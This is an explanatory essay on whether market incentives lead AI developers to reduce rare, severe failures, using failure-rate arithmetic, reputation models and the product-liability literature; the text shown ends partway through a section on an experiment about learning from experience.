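# Rare AI failures at large scale and whether markets make developers prevent them

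## How rare failures add up, and how buyers judge quality

A rare AI failure is a seriously harmful output or action that an AI system produces in only a tiny share of its uses. Such failures can still be numerous, because the large language models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini answer so many requests. A model that fails this way once in a million uses will seem faultless to almost everyone who pays for it, but it will fail thousands of times across billions of uses. Reducing that number depends on whether anyone has enough commercial reason to do it, as well as on engineering.

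A developer is a company that trains a model and sells access to it, such as OpenAI or Google. A deployer is a business that builds the model into its own product, as a bank does when it puts a chatbot on its website. A buyer is anyone who pays for access, from a single subscriber to a large company, so deployers are buyers too.

### What counts as a failure

A failure here means a harmful output or action: a chatbot gives a parent the wrong dose of a medicine for a child, or an agent (a model that carries out tasks by itself, using software tools) deletes a client's records. Outages and clumsy answers don't count, because customers notice them within days and complain or leave, which gives developers a clear reason to fix them. This definition is narrower than the usual engineering one. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) uses the standard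 definition from the study of critical systems, under which a failure is any departure from specified or expected behaviour, including an outage.

The failure rate, written p, is the share of uses in which the system does something seriously wrong. Calculating it requires counting the total number of uses, which means deciding what counts as one use. For a chatbot, the natural choice is one request and its answer. The choice is harder for an agent, because counting steps and counting tasks can give very different rates for the same system. If each step had a one-in-a-million chance of a serious failure, a task of 500 steps would have a chance of about 1 in 2,000.

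Some failures do far more damage than others, so risk depends on more than how often a system fails. Bloomfield and Rushby give the usual formula, in which risk is the severity of a harm multiplied by its frequency. Tail risk is the expected harm from events that are very unlikely in any one use. For example, if the average failure does $10,000 of harm and one use in a million fails, the tail risk is one cent per use.

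### An invented example

In an invented example, a model handles one billion uses a day and fails once per million uses. That failure rate is about what Bloomfield and Rushby have in mind when they write that a system fails "very rarely".

At a billion uses a day and one failure per million uses, the model fails 1,000 times a day, or 365,000 times a year. A person who uses it 10 times a day, or 3,650 times a year, has roughly a 1 in 274 chance of encountering a failure in a year. If 100 million such people accounted for all the use, more than 99.6 million of them would get through the year without seeing a failure. But a company whose software calls the model 100 million times a year should expect about 100 failures.

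The example treats every use as equally risky, which real uses are not. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, give each request its own probability of producing the bad behaviour. The chance of at least one failure in n requests is then

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ),

which shrinks to 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ when all the probabilities are equal. They find that much of the danger often sits in the few requests with the highest probabilities. For the yearly total this makes no difference: the expected number of failures is the sum of the individual probabilities, however unevenly they fall, and so it is still the average p times the number of uses. For one person it can make a great deal of difference. Somebody who only ever asks for recipes may face almost no risk, while somebody who talks to the chatbot through a mental health crisis may face far more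 than 1 in 274.

A billion uses a day is, if anything, a low estimate. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) reported 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026, and Google's Gemini app had reached 1 billion users by late October, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026). Companies rarely publish counts of uses, but in August 2025, according to Samaa TV, ChatGPT was handling more than 3 billion messages a day from about 700 million weekly users. At that rate of a little over four messages a day per weekly user, 1.2 billion weekly users would send about 5 billion messages a day. The rate may well have risen since then. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reported that people were sending 50% more messages a day six months after signing up than they had at the start.

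Counts of chat messages also leave out traffic from other companies' software. CTV News reported that OpenAI's models had reached more than two million businesses by the end of July 2026. By October, Google's interface for outside software was processing nearly 32 billion tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) every minute, or about 46 trillion a day, according to *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (Rijo, 2026). The number of uses depends on the length of a typical call, but assuming 10,000 tokens a call, it is between four and five billion a day.

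### What a clean record proves

Suppose the person in the example has used the model for a year and nothing has gone wrong. What does that show about p?

If the failure rate is p and uses are independent, the chance of n uses without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. For any reasonably large n, the value of p that makes this chance 5% is very close to 3/n. Statisticians call the result the rule of three: after n trials without a failure, one can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n, but not that it is below any lower limit.

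| Uses without a failure | Failure rate is below (95% confidence) | Time for a person at 10 uses a day | Time for a company at 100 million uses a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in 333 | 100 days | 5 minutes |
| 3,650 | 1 in 1,217 | 1 year | 19 minutes |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 82 years | 26 hours |
| 3 million | 1 in a million | 820 years | 11 days |
| 3 billion | 1 in a billion | 820,000 years | 30 years |

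So a year without failures lets our user rule out a failure rate worse than about 1 in 1,200, which is about 800 times the true rate. Confirming a rate of one in a million from personal experience would take 3 million uses without a failure, or about 820 years. Even then, the user would probably see a failure, because at a true rate of exactly one in a million, 3 million uses produce three failures on average and the chance of seeing none is only about 5%.

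Bloomfield and Rushby put the same difficulty in terms of prediction. If a system has run for n hours without failing, and nothing else is known about it, the chance that it will run for another n hours without failing is only about 50–50. In the example, the true chance of a second clean year is better than 99.6%, but the user knows that only because the example stipulates p. A user who knew only that the first year was clean could put the chance of a second at little better than even.

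Both results also assume that the trials are a random sample of the uses that matter, and that somebody judges every outcome correctly. Bloomfield and Rushby stress that these conditions are demanding, since using a system "randomly" is not the same as sampling from real use. A thousand failure-free conversations about spreadsheets are weak evidence about conversations on medication. A buyer who recognises only one failure in ten needs ten times as many apparently failure-free uses to reach the same conclusion, which would take our user about 8,200 years.

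Engineers in other industries achieve very low failure rates by studying a design until they have good reason to think it contains few faults or none. Testing alone would take too long. The target for airliners is about one catastrophic failure in a billion hours, and testing for that long would take around 115,000 years, or more than a century with 1,000 copies running at once. Bloomfield and Rushby calculate that, for someone already 95% confident that there are no faults, n hours without failure justify expecting about 10n more. They regard understanding a design this well as infeasible for present AI systems, whose inner workings come from training on examples and are opaque. If they are right, a buyer of AI has to rely on the record of use much more than an airline does.

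### Average-case and worst-case behaviour

Average-case reliability is how well a system performs over typical uses, and worst-case behaviour is the most harmful things it does, however rarely. A system can have excellent average-case reliability and poor worst-case behaviour. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* explains that this can happen because developers typically train models to maximise average performance, which can fail to control the probability of very rare, very harmful events. If the failure rate rose tenfold, from one in a million to one in 100,000, the average success rate would fall by less than a thousandth of a percentage point.

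In another invented example, Model A gives a good answer 90% of the time and fails harmfully once in a million uses, while Model B gives a good answer 95% of the time and fails harmfully once in 100,000. Our user would get an extra good answer from B about every other day, and would probably soon notice. B's harmful failures are ten times as common, but about 96 in 100 people who used it at this rate would see none in a year. At a billion uses a day, B would do serious harm 3.65 million times a year and A 365,000 times.

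Ordinary testing would not distinguish A from B either. Test sets usually hold hundreds to thousands of questions, as Jones and colleagues point out, while deployed models answer billions a day. On a random test of 1,000 questions, A has a 0.1% chance of showing a failure and B about 1%, so both would almost certainly pass. The Alignment Research Center warns that for still rarer events, even billions of samples might contain no example. A developer can run far larger tests than a buyer can and may be able to read the logs of real use, so its estimate of p may be much better than the buyer's.

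### Which qualities a buyer can judge

Economists sort goods by when a buyer can judge their quality. A buyer can judge a search good, such as a desk or a shirt, before paying. They can judge an experience good, such as a restaurant meal or a haircut, only by using it. They cannot judge a credence good even afterwards, because they lack the expertise or because finding out would cost more than it is worth. After many car repairs, for example, the car runs but the owner never learns whether it needed the new part.

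Few products fall wholly into one class, and a chatbot subscription has qualities of all three kinds. Buyers can see the price in advance, and within a week or two they learn how well the model drafts a letter or fixes a program. A failure rate of one in a million is a credence quality for a single subscriber, who would need centuries to learn it. For the company with 100 million calls a year, it is closer to an experience quality, because 100 failures will pass through its systems in that time, though somebody there still has to recognise them. A wrong answer about tax may surface only in an audit two years later, and by then nobody may connect it with the chatbot.

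The distinction matters because buyers of experience goods can discipline sellers fairly well by not buying again. A restaurant that serves bad food, for example, loses its regulars. Where buyers cannot learn quality from repeat purchases, they have to rely on something else, such as the seller's reputation, a warranty, an inspector or the law. How well those work for AI is a separate question.

There is a further difficulty that better information would not cure. An externality is a cost that falls on someone who is neither the buyer nor the seller. Say a clinic pays for an AI agent to manage its appointments, and the agent cancels an urgent scan. The patient bears the harm, having neither bought the agent nor sold it. Compare a subscriber who follows dangerous medical advice from a chatbot. The harm there falls on the buyer, so it is not an externality, even though the buyer had no way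 to see it coming. If p were printed on the label, the subscriber could choose a safer model or pay more for one. The clinic could read the same label and still choose the cheaper agent, so long as the patient's loss cost it little. (People on free plans fit awkwardly into this scheme. They pay nothing, so they cannot withhold a fee, but the developer may still lose something if they leave.)

At $10,000 a failure, the hypothetical model with a billion daily uses causes $3.65 billion of harm a year. That is $36.50 for each of its 100 million users, an amount few of them would think about even if they knew of it. The developer's decisions depend on the share of harm the seller bears, written α, which is the fraction that returns to the developer as lost sales, payouts, fines or other costs. Preventing all the failures is worth $3.65 billion a year to the developer if α is 1, but only $36.5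 million if α is 0.01. In the second case, any safety work that costs more than $36.5 million a year loses money, however much harm it would prevent.

The arithmetic doesn't determine whether the developer bears the total or only what each buyer happens to notice. α could be close to zero if the people who experience failures are few, scattered and unsure what happened to them. It could even be above 1 if a single notorious case drove away millions of customers who would never have been harmed.

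## The case that the market already punishes rare failures

On one view, α is already high enough to make prevention profitable. Buyers who hear of a serious failure switch to other developers, and developers, knowing this, spend money to prevent failures. This works even if most buyers never see a failure themselves, as long as someone does and the news spreads.

### What business buyers ask for

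Daniela Amodei, president and co-founder of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, argues that safety helps a developer sell its models. In an interview at Stanford that McDowell (2026) published, she said that most of Anthropic's revenue comes from businesses, and that businesses do not want models that are unsafe or that hallucinate (state falsehoods as fact) more often. She said that safety and revenue were "100% in alignment" until recently. In Sixth Street's *A Conversation with Daniela Amodei, Co-Founder and President of Anthropic*, a podcast recorded in January 2026, she said that Anthropic's safety techniques had brought in business customers and that competitors then found they had to offer similar guardrails. She calls this a race to the top. If she is right, one careful developer can raise safety standards across the industry without a law requiring it.

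Some evidence comes from buyers. Kahn (2025), in *Anthropic is all in on 'AI safety'*, reports several who wanted more safety and quotes none who asked for less. An executive at the software company Salesforce told Kahn that its customers, especially in finance and health care, had pushed the company towards a closer relationship with Anthropic because they thought Claude was more secure than its rivals. A survey by Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, put Anthropic's share of the business market at about a third, against 25% for OpenAI and about 20% for Google. OpenAI disputes those numbers, but figures that it and Anthropic gave their own investors also put Anthropic slightly ahead in sales of model access for other companies' software, at $3.1 billion to $2.9 billion.

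We can't tell from market share why customers chose Claude, though. Kahn says it won them largely by doing better at the tasks they cared about, above all coding. The design company Figma chose it for the quality of its code, and Microsoft switched to it for spreadsheets and presentations. Much of the reliability that Anthropic's executives say customers value is also average-case reliability, such as whether the model follows instructions, which customers find out within weeks. The argument extends to one-in-a-million failures only if the work that reduces common failures also reduces rare ones, or if customers have some other way to learn about the rare ones.

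Amodei qualified her view at Stanford, saying that models now improve so fast that safety and sales conflict over time. Anthropic had held back its new Mythos class of models because of the risk of cyberattacks, although customers wanted access. Her brother Dario, Anthropic's chief executive, has said that the company's safety work makes commercial pressure "even harder for ourselves" (Fortune, 2026). Business buyers may also respond to safety differently from everyone else. *What Anthropic's Dario Amodei can learn from the airline industry's painful lesson* (Gioino, 2026) argues that talk of danger reassures engineers and corporate customers but alarms the public, and that airlines dropped safety from their advertising for that reason. That argument is only about advertising, though, and an airline that doesn't advertise its safety can still have strong commercial reasons to avoid crashes.

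### Lost sales

In *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability*, Polinsky and Shavell (2010) doubt that, for many widely sold products, society gains enough from letting customers sue manufacturers for harm to justify the litigation costs. This is partly because the fear of losing sales already pushes manufacturers towards safety. Their argument is about products in general and does not mention AI.

They start by assuming that buyers know the risks. If a $25 guard on a chainsaw prevents $100 of expected injuries, buyers will pay $25 more for a saw that has one, and manufacturers will fit it. If users of the invented model knew that its failures cause $36.50 of harm a year per user, and if all of that harm fell on them, they would pay up to $36.50 a year more for a version without the failures. Any developer that could supply one for less would make money by doing so.

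Real buyers know much less than that. But Polinsky and Shavell collect cases in which buyers learned of a danger and sales collapsed:

| Product | What buyers learned | What happened to sales |
|---|---|---|
| Tylenol painkiller, 1982 | Seven people died after taking contaminated capsules | Market share fell from 35% to 5% |
| Odwalla juices, 1996 | *E. coli* bacteria killed one person and made sixty others ill | Sales fell 90% |
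| Audi cars, mid-1980s | Reports of sudden acceleration | US sales fell 69%, from 74,000 in 1985 to 22,943 in 1988 |
| Suzuki Samurai, 1988 | *Consumer Reports* called it unsafe to drive | Sales fell 63% |
| Firestone tyres | The company recalled them | Worldwide sales fell 50% |
| Perrier water in the UK | Benzene contamination | Market share fell from 32% to 17% in a month |
| Mattel toys, 2007 | A recall over lead | Sales fell 19% |

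Tylenol is the most useful of these cases here. Seven deaths are very few compared with the number of people who took the drug, so buyers were reacting to a failure with a very low probability. They also came back fairly quickly. The brand's share had recovered to 24% by late December 1982, after its maker introduced tamper-resistant packaging and gave out coupons for free Tylenol. Audi is an awkward case because a US government study later blamed the drivers. Polinsky and Shavell still count it as evidence that buyers' beliefs about safety strongly affect what they buy. That is true, but the incentive is rather noisy if a seller can lose two-thirds of its sales over a fault that may not exist.

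Buyers also reward safety. Volvo has been able to charge more for its cars, apparently because of their crash-test results and safety features. Cirrus became the best-selling maker of four-seat, single-engine aircraft in significant part because it fitted parachutes that lower the whole plane to the ground.

Polinsky and Shavell say that ordinary buyers can learn about product safety from the press, television, the internet and government agencies. They estimate that America's ten largest newspapers, with a paid circulation above eight million, published 2,800 articles on the subject in 2009. That estimate is rough, because it doubles six months of results from a keyword search, and an article with "product" near "safety" may contain no warning about a dangerous product. They accept that buyers see only a small fraction of such coverage and may misjudge what they do see. Buyers may underestimate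 or overestimate risks, but in some of the research Polinsky and Shavell cite, people overestimated the risk from unlikely product accidents, which would make the market punish rare failures more heavily.

The argument depends heavily on how widely a product is sold. When a popular drug or car has a safety problem, tens of thousands of people may be at risk, so journalists and regulators take an interest. A fault in a space heater that a local firm sells in small numbers might get only a brief mention. Large sellers also have more sales to lose, and often several product lines that a scandal could damage. By this reasoning, the market should discipline the makers of ChatGPT and Gemini unusually well, because few products have ever had so many users.

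Polinsky and Shavell make a concession, however, that matters a good deal for AI. Sales may fall only slightly, or not at all, when a harm is small, infrequent, hard to trace to the product, slow to appear, or concealed. They say this can be true even of widely sold products. Rare failures of a popular AI model fit both halves of their argument, so the market's response depends on whether anyone adds the failures up. (Polinsky and Shavell also accept that lost sales do nothing for victims who were never customers, like the patient whose scan the clinic's agent cancelled.)

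Goldberg and Zipursky (2010), in *The Easy Case for Products Liability Law*, called the evidence "surprisingly scant" and dismissed the stories of lost sales as anecdotes. They argued that the Tylenol episode involved criminal tampering with the capsules, so it was not obviously a case of buyers judging a product's safety. They also objected that Polinsky and Shavell want statistical proof that lawsuits reduce accidents, yet accept a handful of episodes and some figures on media coverage as evidence about markets. Buyers also learn about defects late. Defective Firestone tyres had probably caused several hundred deaths over several years before the recall that halved the company's sales. Journalists sometimes get the story from lawsuits, in which case part of what looks like market discipline depends on the courts.

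In their rejoinder, *A Skeptical Attitude About Product Liability Is Justified*, Polinsky and Shavell (2010) said their critics had dismissed the examples without disputing their validity, and had not challenged the idea that widely sold goods get more media attention. Both points are fair, and the examples do establish that buyers can inflict enormous losses over rare failures. But Polinsky and Shavell chose them because sales fell, so the examples don't show how often a dangerous product kept its customers, which determines whether a developer should expect such losses.

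### Reputation as a bond

Fear of lost sales can prevent failures only if it influences developers before anything goes wrong. Economists explain this by treating a seller's reputation as a bond, with future profit as the money the seller forfeits if it misbehaves.

Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, gave the idea its standard form. They assume that no court enforces promises about quality and that managers care only about wealth. A seller can promise high quality, deliver low quality and keep the savings, but only once. Buyers share information freely, so by the next period everyone knows and nobody trusts the seller again.

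A simplified version shows what the seller weighs up. Suppose it earns a profit of π each period while it takes care, and could save s in a period by cutting back. If it cuts back, buyers find out with probability d and it loses all future profit. A dollar next period is worth δ dollars today, with δ a little below 1. The future profit at stake is then worth

δπ + δ²π + δ³π + … = δπ/(1 − δ)

today. Cutting care for one period gains s and puts that sum at risk with probability d, so the seller stays careful if s ≤ dδπ/(1 − δ), or equivalently

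π ≥ s(1 − δ)/(δd).

(A seller that planned to cut care in every period until somebody caught it would face the same condition.) With δ = 0.9 and s = 1, the profit needed to keep the seller careful depends on d as follows:

| Chance of discovery per period, d | Profit per period needed, π |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.11 |
| 0.1 | 1.11 |
| 0.01 | 11.1 |

If skimping on care is certain to be discovered, a seller will spend a dollar on care to protect a profit of only 11 cents a period, because it expects to keep earning that profit for years. If the chance of discovery is 1 in 100, the seller will spend that dollar only if its profit is more than $11 a period.

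Klein and Leffler assumed that d was 1 and still found that reputation could fail. Where competition has driven prices down to cost, π is zero, so the seller has nothing to lose and will always cheat. Buyers who want assured quality therefore have to pay more than the good costs to make, and the excess keeps the seller honest. They trace this idea to Adam Smith, who noted that goldsmiths earned more than equally skilled workmen because customers had to trust them with precious metals.

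AI developers may have that kind of profit to protect, but this depends on forecasts of future earnings. Kahn reports that in 2025 Anthropic was on course to spend $2.8 billion more cash than it took in, and that it projected breaking even in 2028. A company losing money can still have a great deal at stake if it expects large profits later. Rivals' models were considerably cheaper than Claude, but most businesses were willing to pay extra for even slightly better accuracy on essential tasks. Kahn expects that this could change as the models become more alike. If it did, the price premium would shrink and the bond would weaken.

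Sellers can have an incentive to maintain quality even if not every buyer learns of every lapse. A later paper, *Quality-Ensuring Profits*, shows that a seller may keep quality up even if buyers spot flaws only some of the time, because it does not want to lose those who would notice on a given visit. Imperfect detection therefore weakens the incentive but does not eliminate it. For an AI developer, the size of this effect depends on how large d is.

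### Why scale may make discovery likelier

Klein and Leffler give one reason to expect d to rise with a seller's size. If buyers learn mainly from friends and family, they learn faster about a large firm because those people are more likely to have bought from it. Hundreds of millions of people use the same few chatbots, so warnings about them should spread quickly.

There is also a simple statistical reason. Let q be the chance that any one failure becomes widely known with the model's name attached. If the model fails F times a year, the chance that at least one failure becomes known is

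d = 1 − (1 − q)^F.

Suppose that q is 1 in 100,000. The invented model with a billion uses a day fails 365,000 times a year, which makes d about 97%. A model with the same failure rate and a thousandth of the traffic fails 365 times a year, which makes d about 0.4%. With s = 1 and δ = 0.9 as before, the large developer must earn at least 0.11 a year to stay careful, while the small one must earn about 30. The large developer will usually also have bigger profits. If safety work is mostly a cost per model, as training is, s does not grow in proportion to the number of users, though π may.

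At this scale, a careless developer is nearly certain to be exposed within a year even if the public hears about only one in 100,000 of its rare failures. This is probably the best reply to the worry that hardly any user ever sees a one-in-a-million failure.

The market can punish a rare failure only if somebody recognises it as a failure and connects it to the right developer. Klein and Leffler observe that when buyers can't tell which firm made a bad product, the lost sales fall on the whole industry and no single firm has much reason to improve. A bank's customer, for example, may not know whose model runs the bank's chatbot. The news must also reach people who can act on it, and they must have another supplier to go to.

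Buyers must also be able to tell a careless developer from a careful one, and here scale can work against them. Careful developers have failures too. Call the chance that a careful developer suffers a widely known failure in a year d₀. If buyers desert any developer after one such failure, the condition for staying careful becomes

π ≥ s(1 − δ + δd₀)/(δ(d − d₀)).

If care cuts the failure rate tenfold, to one in ten million, and q stays at 1 in 100,000, then d₀ is about 31% and the profit needed rises from 0.11 to about 0.62. If better publicity raises q to 1 in 10,000, the profit needed rises to about 42. A careless developer is then practically certain to suffer a scandal each year, but a careful one also has a 97% chance of one. The developer gains almost nothing from care, because buyers will probably abandon it either way.

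Buyers could avoid this by comparing how many failures each developer has. In the last example, the careless developer would have about 37 well-known failures a year and the careful one about four, an obvious difference. But buyers would have to count failures instead of reacting to the first, and they would need to know roughly how much each developer's system was used. Otherwise, a developer with the same failure rate but ten times the traffic would look ten times as careless.

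### Large buyers as poolers of experience

Some buyers can do this counting on their own. A company that calls a model 100 million times a year gathers in one place the experience of more than 27,000 people who each use it 10 times a day. In the earlier example, model A fails once in a million calls and model B once in 100,000, so the company should expect about 100 failures a year from A or 1,000 from B. Even if its staff recognised only one failure in ten, they would see about 10 from A or 100 from B, more than enough to tell the models apart.

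Polinsky and Shavell rely on well-informed buyers of this sort. They expect doctors to know a fair amount about the harm that prescription drugs do, and so to discipline drug makers on behalf of patients. However, no doctor treats enough people to be likely to see a one-in-a-million reaction. Polinsky and Shavell also argue that aircraft buyers have strong reasons to study the risks. They criticise a court for holding the supplier of an airport de-icing boom liable to promote safety without asking whether the supplier would have made its booms safe anyway to keep the airlines' business.

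A large deployer has an advantage over a doctor because its software can record every call. It also has bargaining power, since a developer that ignores one subscriber's complaint will hesitate to ignore a bank that spends millions. Salesforce's customers exerted this kind of pressure, though Kahn does not report whether they had counted failures or were relying on reputation.

Small buyers may benefit without doing anything. According to *Quality-Ensuring Profits*, the presence of some discerning customers can be enough to make a seller maintain quality, because it wants to keep their business. If a developer sells the same model to banks and to individual subscribers, the subscribers get whatever safety the banks insisted on. But the developer might give its largest customers extra safeguards that subscribers don't get. A bank's records also cover only what people ask a bank, so they would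 contain little about how the model handles a child's dose of medicine.

Also, not every deployer is large. A firm that made a million calls a year and recognised one failure in ten would expect to recognise 0.1 failures a year from A and one from B. It would have a more than one-in-three chance of recognising no failures from B in a year, so it could easily mistake B, the worse model, for a good one.

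### Competition along the supply chain

Even if deployers can judge safety, they do not train the underlying model. In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, Tsoy (2026) examines how much their concern about safety influences the developer. The paper uses a mathematical model in which one developer sells access to several competing deployers, such as travel agencies that each put a chatbot on their website. A chatbot might give a customer bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, which could damage the agency's reputation or get it fined.

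The developer moves first and decides how much safety training to do. Each deployer then bargains with it over the access fee, chooses how much further training to do itself, and competes with the others for customers. A deployer's cost per unit of output is

a + b/N^β,

where N is the effective amount of safety data behind its chatbot, b reflects how much it loses when that data is inadequate, β is how quickly more data helps, and a is the cost that would remain even with a perfectly trained model. N equals k + n^ρ, with k the deployer's own data and n the developer's. The exponent ρ lies between 0 and 1 because general-purpose data is less useful to a travel agency than its own.

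Tsoy finds that competition generally pushes deployers to spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's total profits. A deployer with fewer accidents has lower costs and can take customers from its rivals, so part of its gain is their loss. In Tsoy's equations, a cut in costs is worth (2 + γ(m − 2))/(2 − γ) times as much to the deployer that makes it as to the industry, where m is the number of deployers and γ, between 0 and 1, measures how alike their products are. With five deployers and γ at 0.5, the ratio is about 2.3. If β is 1, each deployer then aims for about 1.5 times as much safety data as would be best for their joint profits. However, adding rivals can lower total investment in safety, because competition also reduces each firm's profits and with them the money it can gain from investing.

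The developer's incentive is weaker. Tsoy assumes that it pays nothing directly when an accident happens, so it gains from safety only because deployers will pay higher fees for a safer model. Its training helps all deployers at once, which gives it a strong reason to invest that grows with the number of customers. But bargaining leaves it with only part of the value it creates. When deployers pay by subscription and also do some training of their own, the developer uses only φ^(1/(1−ρ)) of the data that would maximise joint profits, where φ is its bargaining power. If φ and ρ are both one half, that is a quarter. The deployers would collectively be better off paying for more, but each negotiates separately and none pays on behalf of the rest. So α for the developer could be well below 1 even if every deployer bore the full cost of its own chatbot's failures.

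Tsoy excludes catastrophic risks and considers only lesser errors that become steadily less frequent as safety data accumulates. The model also assumes that deployers pay for accidents in proportion to use, as though every accident reduced their profits. If an agency's chatbot misleads a customer and the agency never finds out, perhaps because the customer blamed the airline, the agency loses nothing, and competition gives it no reason to pay to prevent the next failure.

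## The case that buyers cannot price what they rarely see

The opposing view is that buyers notice too few failures to reward a developer for preventing them. If so, α is small, and a self-interested developer will skip safety work whose total benefit to everyone is well above its cost.

### How much safety work pays for itself

Suppose a developer spends x dollars a year on care, meaning anything that makes serious failures rarer, such as safety training or testing. The failure rate is

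p(x) = p₀e^(−kx),

where p₀ is the rate with no special care and k measures how well the spending works. Each extra dollar achieves less than the one before. With N uses a year and h dollars of harm per failure, the developer's total cost is

x + αNh·p(x).

That cost is lowest when one more dollar of care saves the developer exactly one dollar of harm, which happens when αNhk·p(x) = 1. The failure rate that remains is

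p = 1/(αNhk).

A developer with α = 1 bears all the harm from its failures, so it keeps the combined cost of harm and care as low as possible. Economists would call the resulting failure rate efficient. If the developer bears only a tenth of the harm (α = 0.1), it stops reducing failures at ten times the efficient rate.

In the running example, a model with no special care fails once in a million uses and does $3.65 billion of harm a year, or $36.50 for each of 100 million users. Suppose that every $100 million a year spent on care cuts the failure rate by about 63%, which makes k equal to 1 per $100 million. (That figure is invented, like the rest of the example.)

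| Share of harm the seller bears, α | Spending on care per year | Remaining failure rate | Failures per year | Harm per year | Harm plus care |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $360 million | 1 in 36.5 million | 10,000 | $100 million | $460 million |
| 0.1 | $129 million | 1 in 3.65 million | 100,000 | $1 billion | $1.13 billion |
| 0.01 | Nothing | 1 in a million | 365,000 | $3.65 billion | $3.65 billion |

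When α falls from 1 to 0.1, the developer saves about $230 million on care and causes $900 million more harm. When α is below about 0.027, even the first dollar spent on care loses money, so the developer spends nothing on it.

The formula supports the optimists in one respect, which is that the remaining failure rate falls as N grows. A fix made once in training protects every user, so a developer with ten times the traffic would aim for a rate ten times lower, even if α stayed the same. But the number of failures, N × p, equals 1/(αhk), which does not depend on N. At an α of 0.1, the developer in the example would accept 100,000 failures a year whether its model handled one billion uses a day or ten billion.

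Daughety and Reinganum (2010), in *Economic Analysis of Products Liability*, find a similar benefit of scale when they treat safety research as an investment that costs the same however many units the firm sells. Developing a reliable airbag, for example, costs no more for a million cars than for a thousand. A firm that expects large sales therefore invests more in care, and dividing a market among more firms can reduce the care each one takes. If ten equal developers shared the traffic in the earlier example, each with an α of 1, they would spend more on care in total but have 100,000 failures a year between them instead of 10,000.

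Some safeguards don't have this benefit of scale. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review with contributions from more than 100 experts, describes filters that screen a model's inputs and outputs. These filters are very effective against accidental harm, but they use extra computing power. If a filter costs a fixed amount per use, its total cost and benefit both grow with traffic, so a developer with a billion uses a day has no more reason to pay for a better filter than one with a million.

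### When buyers cannot see care

A developer could have an α of 1 without ever being sued. If buyers can see how much care a seller takes, they will pay for it, as they would for the chainsaw guard. Daughety and Reinganum show that the seller then chooses the efficient level of care, even if the law never makes the seller pay for an injury.

If buyers cannot see how much care a seller takes, the price depends on the care they expect rather than the care the seller takes, so the seller saves money by doing the minimum. Sensible buyers realise this and pay only what a carelessly made product is worth to them. Daughety and Reinganum compare this to the market for used cars, where buyers who can't tell a good car from a bad one won't pay the full value of a good one.

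A lot of value is lost in this case, even though nobody has been fooled. Subscribers in the running example would pay $36.50 less per year than they would for a model that never failed. Efficient care would cost $3.60 per user and leave $1 of expected harm, so a developer that could prove it took this much care would gain $31.90 per user, or $3.19 billion a year.

That large reward for finding a proof is the best objection to this view. In the standard theory of disclosure, the safest seller publishes its record because it can then charge more. The next safest does the same so that buyers don't mistake it for a less safe one, and so on until only the worst seller has a reason to keep quiet, so no law is needed. But the theory assumes that disclosure costs little and that buyers can believe it.

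Proof of a very low failure rate is expensive and hard to believe. By the rule of three, showing that a model fails less than once in 36.5 million uses would take about 110 million randomly chosen uses without a failure. Paying people a dollar to judge each use would cost $110 million. Engineers in some other industries can supplement testing with knowledge of the design, but Bengio and colleagues say that computer scientists cannot yet give robust, quantifiable assurances that an AI system will avoid specific harmful behaviours. They add that developers keep private much of what they learn from their own testing.

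A high price can sometimes be evidence that a product is safe. If safer goods cost more to make, a careful seller can set a price so high that a careless one would lose money by copying it, compared with charging less. The careless seller has lower costs, so it loses more profit on each customer the high price drives away. This signal probably works badly for AI. If developers make a model safer through training, a safe answer costs about as much to produce as an unsafe one, so a careless developer can copy a careful one's price at no disadvantage.

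### When buyers misjudge the risk

Buyers may also misjudge how dangerous a product is. The economist Michael Spence studied this problem in 1977. According to Daughety and Reinganum's summary, he found that a competitive market without liability does not produce the right amount of care if consumers overestimate or underestimate safety.

Suppose subscribers can compare developers but perceive only a tenth of the risk. They estimate the expected harm at $3.65 a year instead of $36.50, so they will pay at most $3.65 extra for a model that never fails. A developer gets back ten cents for every dollar of harm it prevents, so its α is 0.1, and its model fails 100,000 times a year instead of 10,000.

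Buyers can also be right about the risk and still give developers no reason to reduce it. If everyone correctly believed that the average chatbot fails once in a million uses, but assumed that all chatbots were the same, no developer would gain customers by making its chatbot safer. If people instead overestimated the risk tenfold, they would use chatbots less, but they would still reward a careful developer only if they could tell that its chatbot was safer. It may also cost a developer less to reassure people than to make its chatbot safer.

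People who underestimate a product's risk also tend to use it too much. Polinsky and Rogerson (1983) examine this in *Products Liability, Consumer Misperceptions, and Market Power*. Sellers with little competition tend to sell too little, which can partly offset the overuse. This changes how much people buy but doesn't make each use safer.

Well-informed customers may also help everyone else less than optimists expect. According to *Product safety, contracts, and liability* (2020), firms choose a product's level of safety to suit customers who are undecided about buying it, whose needs may differ from the average buyer's. A bank that has built its software around one model might know the model's failure rate precisely and still stay because switching would cost too much. The customers who are ready to leave may be casual users who face little risk and have never thought about it.

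### What people learn from using something

Experimental evidence suggests that people give rare events too little weight when they learn about them from experience. In *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (Hertwig, Barron and colleagues, 2004), 100 students in Haifa chose between pairs of gambles for real money. Half read the outcomes and probabilities. The other half saw two unlabelled buttons, and each press showed a random outcome from that button's gamble. They could press the buttons as often as they liked before choosing which gamble to play for money.

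Each student saw three of the six pairs. The amounts below are in points worth two cents each, and "rare" means a probability of 20% or less.

| Gamble with the rare outcome | Alternative | Chose the gamble after reading about it | Chose the gamble after sampling it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win 4, with a 20% chance of winning nothing | Win 3 for certain | 36% | 88% |
| 20% chance of winning 4 | 25% chance of winning 3 | 64% | 44% |
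| 10% chance of losing 32 | Lose 3 for certain | 36% | 72% |
| Lose 4, with a 20% chance of losing nothing | Lose 3 for certain | 72% | 44% |
| 10% chance of winning 32 | Win 3 for certain | 48% | 20% |
| 2.5% chance of winning 32 | 25% chance of winning 3 | 64% | 12% |

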